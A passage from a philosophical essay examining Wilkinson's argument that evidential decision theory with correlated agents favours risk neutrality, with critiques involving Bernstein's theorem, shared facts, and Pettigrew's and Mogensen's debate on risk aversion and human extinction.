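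The argument gives no verdict when the options have equal expected value, as they do if the group has 37 people. The lead of the spinning world is then a random walk with no tendency to rise or fall. With probability 1 it keeps returning to zero, so neither world stays ahead. Under Expansionism the two worlds are incomparable, whereas a risk-neutral agent would call the options equally good. Wilkinson describes this result as weaker than the risk-neutral verdict but consistent with it. A rescuer could still be cautious in such cases by adopting a further rule that favours the safer option.

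### If the universe might be finite

Nobody knows whether the universe contains infinitely many correlated agents, so let q be the probability that it does. If the number is finite, playing safe might be better, but only by a finite number of lives. If it is infinite, spinning is almost surely better, and by an infinite amount, since its lead grows without limit. A rescuer whose attitude to risk favours playing safe in the finite case therefore has to weigh a probable finite loss from spinning against a probability q of an infinite gain.

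For most risk attitudes, the infinite gain outweighs the loss, because any positive weight is enough when the gain is unlimited. Wilkinson identifies two ways to resist this conclusion. The first is a utility function with an upper limit, so that even an infinite gain adds only a finite amount of utility, which a likelier loss can outweigh. The exponential functions that favour A at every finite n all have such a limit. The second is a risk function that gives some small probabilities no weight at all. Such a function can be continuous, although Wilkinson describes it as discontinuous. For example, it could stay at zero up to a probability of 0.01 and then rise in a straight line to 1.

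How extreme these attitudes have to be depends on q. Wilkinson thinks the cosmological evidence makes q high, perhaps above 0.5. Someone who gave no weight to a probability of 0.1 would save one person for certain rather than take a 10% chance of saving everyone on Earth, which Wilkinson can fairly call bizarre.

In his conclusion, however, Wilkinson writes that EDT implies perfect risk neutrality even if q is as low as 0.01 or 0.001. His discussion of bizarre verdicts covers only probabilities of about 0.1 to 0.5. For smaller probabilities he relies on a footnote citing work, by himself and by Beckstead and Thomas, on the objections to any theory in which some probability of an infinite gain does not outweigh a finite gain. Those objections may be good, but relying on them commits him to a much more disputed position, often called fanaticism, on which even a tiny probability of a large enough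 gain outweighs a modest certain benefit.

Many cautious people would ignore a one-in-a-thousand chance. If the rescuer is one of them and puts q at 0.001, the possibility of an infinite universe gives her no reason to spin. She would then have to ask whether a finite universe is likely to contain enough correlated agents to overcome her caution.

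## When outcomes depend on shared facts, and what follows for the long-term future

The rescue calculations assume that each rescuer's wheel lands independently of the others, but the outcomes of many real gambles depend on shared facts. Wilkinson considers a choice between saving one life for certain and a half chance of saving three. If the gamble is an untested treatment, one agent's success is evidence that the treatment works, and so that other agents who try it will succeed too. The ordinary Law of Large Numbers then no longer applies, because it concerns independent trials.

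### Bernstein's theorem

Wilkinson replies with a version of the law that Bernstein published in 1927 for trials that depend on one another. It requires the gamble to have bounded variance, which rules out prospects whose possible payoffs are too extreme. It also requires the covariance between two agents' results, which measures how much they rise and fall together, to approach zero as the agents get further apart. Wilkinson thinks both conditions hold in practice, at least when the stakes are limited, because the results of our own choices should tell us less about results further away.

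He states the second condition correctly only in a footnote. In the main text, he requires only that the other agents' results become uncorrelated with the first agent's, which is not enough. If the first rescuer has her own wheel and all the others share a second one, their results are uncorrelated with hers, but the average still depends on a single spin.

The theorem is also weaker than Wilkinson says. He writes that the average converges to the expected value with probability 1, but Bernstein's conditions guarantee only convergence in probability. This is too weak for Expansionism, as is the weak law of large numbers for independent trials.

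The difference can matter. Suppose the agents who might save three lives occupy successive shells around some point, with twice as many agents in each shell as in the one before. In the kth shell, there is a 1/k chance that a single coin decides everyone's result, and otherwise each agent has her own coin. The covariances shrink to zero, so both conditions hold. But 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so with probability 1 there are infinitely many shells in which every agent loses. Each such shell contains about half of the agents counted so far, and typically lowers the average from about 1.5 lives to about 0.75, which is less than the safe option saves. The gambling world therefore never stays ahead permanently.

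Wilkinson could close this gap by assuming that the universe is statistically the same everywhere, which rules out shells around a special point. The ergodic theorem, a strong law of large numbers for such uniform patterns, then gives convergence with probability 1 under Bernstein's two conditions.

### Risk that repetition cannot remove

The claim that the covariances vanish is harder to defend, because a gamble can depend on a fact that is the same everywhere, such as what a brain needs in order to be conscious, or whether a certain molecule can block a certain virus. One agent's success in such a gamble is as much evidence about an agent in a remote galaxy as about her neighbour. Gambles like the rescuer's wheel don't raise this problem. In an infinite universe, infinitely many near-copies of her have near-copies of her wheel, and some of those wheels will land as hers does however far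 away they are, but infinitely many others start out slightly differently and land on other numbers.

A shared fact is an unknown feature of the world that affects the outcomes of many agents' gambles at once. Suppose one such fact, equally likely to go either way, sets every agent's chance of saving three lives, and each agent's overall chance is still one half. An agent acting alone would refuse the gamble with either the utility function √v or the risk function r(p) = p². With very many correlated agents, the average number of lives saved per agent settles near one of two values, depending on the fact. The table gives the gamble's score in that case, on a scale where the safe option always scores 1.

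| Chance of success, if the fact is favourable or unfavourable | Average lives saved per agent | Score with √v | Score with r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 or 0.4 | 1.8 or 1.2 | 1.22 | 1.35 |
| 0.9 or 0.1 | 2.7 or 0.3 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| 1 or 0 | 3 or 0 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

When the chances are 0.6 and 0.4, the gamble does better on average however the shared fact turns out. With infinitely many agents, it is better with probability 1 and is preferable under every attitude to risk. The covariances never shrink in this case, so Wilkinson's conclusion can hold even when Bernstein's second condition fails.

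When the chances of winning are 0.9 and 0.1, the gamble is worse than the safe option if the unfavourable fact holds. The agent with the square-root function accepts the gamble, but the agent with r(p) = p² refuses it, and she still refuses when more agents are added. When the chances are 1 and 0, everyone wins or everyone loses. Each agent and her copies then face the same single gamble, and both risk-averse agents refuse it however many copies they have.

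Repetition therefore removes the risk that is independent from agent to agent, but not the risk they share. An evidentialist can still be cautious about shared facts if those facts might make the gamble worse on average than the safe option. In Wilkinson's example, the gamble is worse if its chance of success is below one third. The margin is much smaller in the roulette rescue. Spinning to rescue a group of 38 beats the safe option on average only if the chance of landing on 0 is above 1/38, and a fair wheel's chance is 1/37. A shared flaw that made every wheel land on 0 just 3% less often would make spinning worse.

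### Risk aversion and extinction

Longtermists, who hold that the most urgent moral priority is to secure a long and good future, usually argue from expected value, so it matters to them whether risk aversion is defensible. Wilkinson's paper does not discuss longtermism, but Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, argues that a moderately risk-averse longtermist should prefer to bring humanity to an end. His model has four possible futures, and its unit of value is one year of an extremely happy human life.

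| Future | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Long but mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹¹ | about 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

A donor can do nothing, support the Happy Future Fund, or support the Quiet End Foundation, which works towards a painless end to humanity. The Fund lowers the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000 and the Foundation raises it by the same amount. The other three futures gain or lose probability in proportion. Supporting the Fund clearly has the highest expected value, since a donation to it adds about a billion units.

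Pettigrew then applies REU with the risk function r(p) = p^1.5. This attitude to risk is not extreme. Someone with it would value a coin flip between seeing 100 new species of bird and seeing none at about 35 species for certain. But it gives the long happy future a weight of about 3 in 100 million, roughly 1/300 of its probability. The long miserable future gets a weight of 1.5 in 10 million, which is 1.5 times its probability. The miserable future therefore has nearly five times the weight of the happy one, although it is a hundred times less likely, and the Foundation comes out best.

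The ranking stays the same under large changes to the probability of extinction and to the size of the donor's effect on it, but it is more sensitive to other assumptions. With this risk function, the Fund ranks first if the long happy future is nearly three times as good as Pettigrew assumes (he says 2.5 times), or if donations also modestly improve surviving futures. For more cautious donors, these changes would have to be larger. Pettigrew does not say that anyone should hasten extinction. He expects many readers to conclude instead that something is wrong with the longtermist's theory of value or with consequentialism, but he stays neutral.

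Pettigrew also argues that the conclusion may extend to donors who are not risk-averse themselves. He considers a climber roped to seven others who must decide, without consulting them, whether to attempt a dangerous stretch. Five of the eight would go on and three would turn back. He thinks she should turn back, because when a choice could harm people, the more cautious among them deserve extra weight. Most people are risk-averse, and future people probably will be too, so anyone choosing on their behalf should use a cautious risk function.

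Mogensen (2024) objects to this second argument in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*. He considers two people, Afryea and Beom-seok, who both have the preferences Allais described. One option gives Afryea $1 million for certain and Beom-seok a 10% chance of $5 million. The other gives Afryea an 89% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, and gives Beom-seok an 11% chance of $1 million. Both people prefer the first option. Mogensen arranges the lottery tickets so that, whichever ticket comes up, the two options produce the same pair of prizes and differ at most in who gets which. Total welfare is therefore the same under both options for every ticket. But this means that a rule that applies a risk function to total welfare, as Pettigrew's does, ranks the options as equally good.

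Mogensen argues that if we defer to people's risk attitudes out of respect for them, then in a case involving two people we should choose the option they both prefer. We therefore have to work out how good each option is for each person, given her attitude to risk, before combining the results. This procedure fails when the choice affects who will exist. Someone who might never be born has no level of welfare in the outcomes where she doesn't exist, so her risk-weighted expected welfare is undefined. We could set her welfare in those outcomes at zero, but Mogensen finds it incredible that people who don't exist have any level of welfare.

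Pettigrew replies that we need to justify only our risk function to the people affected, not the choice we make with it. Mogensen answers that this would hardly satisfy Afryea and Beom-seok, because the two options tie under every risk function, so citing their risk function doesn't justify overriding what they both want. Mogensen seems right that respect for possible people gives a risk-neutral donor little reason to become cautious. But his objection doesn't affect Pettigrew's first argument, since a donor who is herself risk-averse isn't deferring to anyone.

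### Whether evidentialists avoid Pettigrew's conclusion

Such a donor might avoid the conclusion if she accepts EDT. Suppose her choice is evidence about the choices of similar donors in other civilisations, each of which faces the probabilities in Pettigrew's model. Suppose also that the civilisations' fates are independent and the donors' choices are perfectly correlated. With r(p) = p^1.5, she then switches from the Foundation to the Fund once there are only nine civilisations, including her own. With r(p) = p², she switches at roughly a thousand. More civilisations mean a higher chance that at least one has a long happy future, and her risk function discounts that higher chance less severely.

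The result changes if the civilisations' outcomes depend on shared facts. In the extreme case, a single unknown fact determines which of the four futures they all get. The donor then faces Pettigrew's original gamble on a larger scale, and she prefers the Foundation however many civilisations there are.

In a less extreme case, each civilisation has its own chance of lasting, but a shared fact determines whether long futures are happy or miserable. Among very many civilisations, the proportion that last is practically fixed, so the only important uncertainty left is whether their futures are happy. The donor should then support the Fund if r(p) is above one half, where p is the probability that long futures are happy. In Pettigrew's model, p is about 0.99 and r(0.99) is about 0.985, so she supports the Fund. If p were 0.6, the Fund would still have the higher expected value, but r(0.6) is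 about 0.46, so she would prefer the Foundation.

EDT therefore blocks Pettigrew's argument on his own optimistic odds, unless the civilisations also share whatever decides whether they last. Some relevant unknowns do look shared. How intense suffering can be, and which kinds of mind can suffer, are presumably the same everywhere. The difficulty of aligning advanced AI (making it reliably pursue the goals its designers intend) depends partly on facts about computation that hold for every civilisation, but also on how carefully each civilisation proceeds, which could vary a great deal. We can't measure the balance between shared and local causes because we have only one civilisation to observe. A risk-averse evidentialist who is pessimistic about the shared causes can reasonably remain risk-averse about the long-term future.

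### Uncertainty about the rest of the world

In *Exceeding Expectations*, Christian Tarsney proposes a route towards risk neutrality that relies on stochastic dominance and does not depend on EDT. Wilkinson cites it in a footnote as a further reason to accept his own conclusion. One option stochastically dominates another if, for each level of value, it gives at least as high a chance of reaching that level, and for some level it gives a higher chance. Neither EU nor REU ranks a dominated option above the one that dominates it.

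In the rescue, considered alone, spinning does not dominate playing safe, because it gives a lower chance of saving at least one person. But an impartial rescuer cares about the total value in the world and is very uncertain how much exists elsewhere. Adding that background uncertainty to both options can make spinning dominant. A standard deviation of about 1,000 lives is enough if the uncertainty follows a Laplace distribution, whose tails fall away exponentially. Under a normal distribution, where extreme values are much rarer, spinning never becomes dominant, however wide the distribution.

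Tarsney's argument applies to causalists as well as evidentialists, and it requires no correlated agents. Our uncertainty about the value of everything in the universe surely exceeds 1,000 lives, so the argument is powerful if the tails of that uncertainty are heavy enough. But it assumes that this background value is independent of the gamble, so shared facts are a problem here too. If long futures tend to be miserable, a donor should be more pessimistic both about the value that already exists in distant civilisations and about the value of helping her own to survive. Uncertainty about which minds matter morally also affects both. Tarsney regards the choice between reducing existential risk and providing more certain near-term benefits as borderline on his theory.

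### If the future has no expected value

Bernstein's other condition, bounded variance, is also doubtful for the long-term future. Wilkinson (2026) argues in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* that the future's total value may not even have an expected value. He imagines that life spreads to settlements so far apart that no disaster can reach them all. If each settlement is at least as likely to found another as to die out, the settlements could last an astronomically large number of years in total, and those years could be good or bad.

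He approximates this prospect with what he calls the Aquila game, in which the probability of a value v falls off roughly as 1/|v|^1.5. This is so slow that the good outcomes contribute an infinite amount to the expected value and the bad outcomes subtract an infinite amount, so the sum is undefined. Even a small probability that the future resembles this game makes the expected value of the whole future undefined.

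The Law of Large Numbers does not help here, because the average of many such games never settles. The average is more spread out than a single game, and its typical size grows in proportion to the number of games, although Wilkinson describes the two as equally spread out in the preprint. Suppose that infinitely many donors each make it slightly more likely that their civilisation plays an independent Aquila game. The difference in value between their world and one in which they did nothing would swing forever between larger and larger positive and negative values, so Expansionism would rank neither world above the other. The rescue avoids this problem if spinning leaves the far future unchanged, because the far future then cancels out of the comparison.

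Risk aversion might even be useful here. A utility function that compresses extreme values, both good and bad, can give the Aquila game a well-defined expected utility, and so lets us rank options that expected value cannot. The preprint's example, a square root, does not compress them enough, but a cube root does. Wilkinson considers this a surprising argument for sensitivity to risk, but he thinks there is an alternative. On his Invariant Value Theory, we ignore an equally small share of probability at the best and worst ends of a prospect, calculate the expected value of the rest, and take the limit as the ignored share shrinks to zero. The symmetrical Aquila game then has a value of zero.

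One objection to the theory is that it violates Independence, the principle that mixing two options with the same third option should not change which of them is better. Wilkinson replies that any theory that keeps Independence must give up some other very plausible condition. The theory also matters to longtermists, because it implies that if the game is skewed towards good outcomes, any increase in humanity's chance of playing it, however slight, is better than any finite benefit to people alive now. But a risk-averse person need not accept the rule for evaluating prospects that leads to this verdict. Correlated agents give her no further reason to accept it, because over many repetitions neither option reliably does better.
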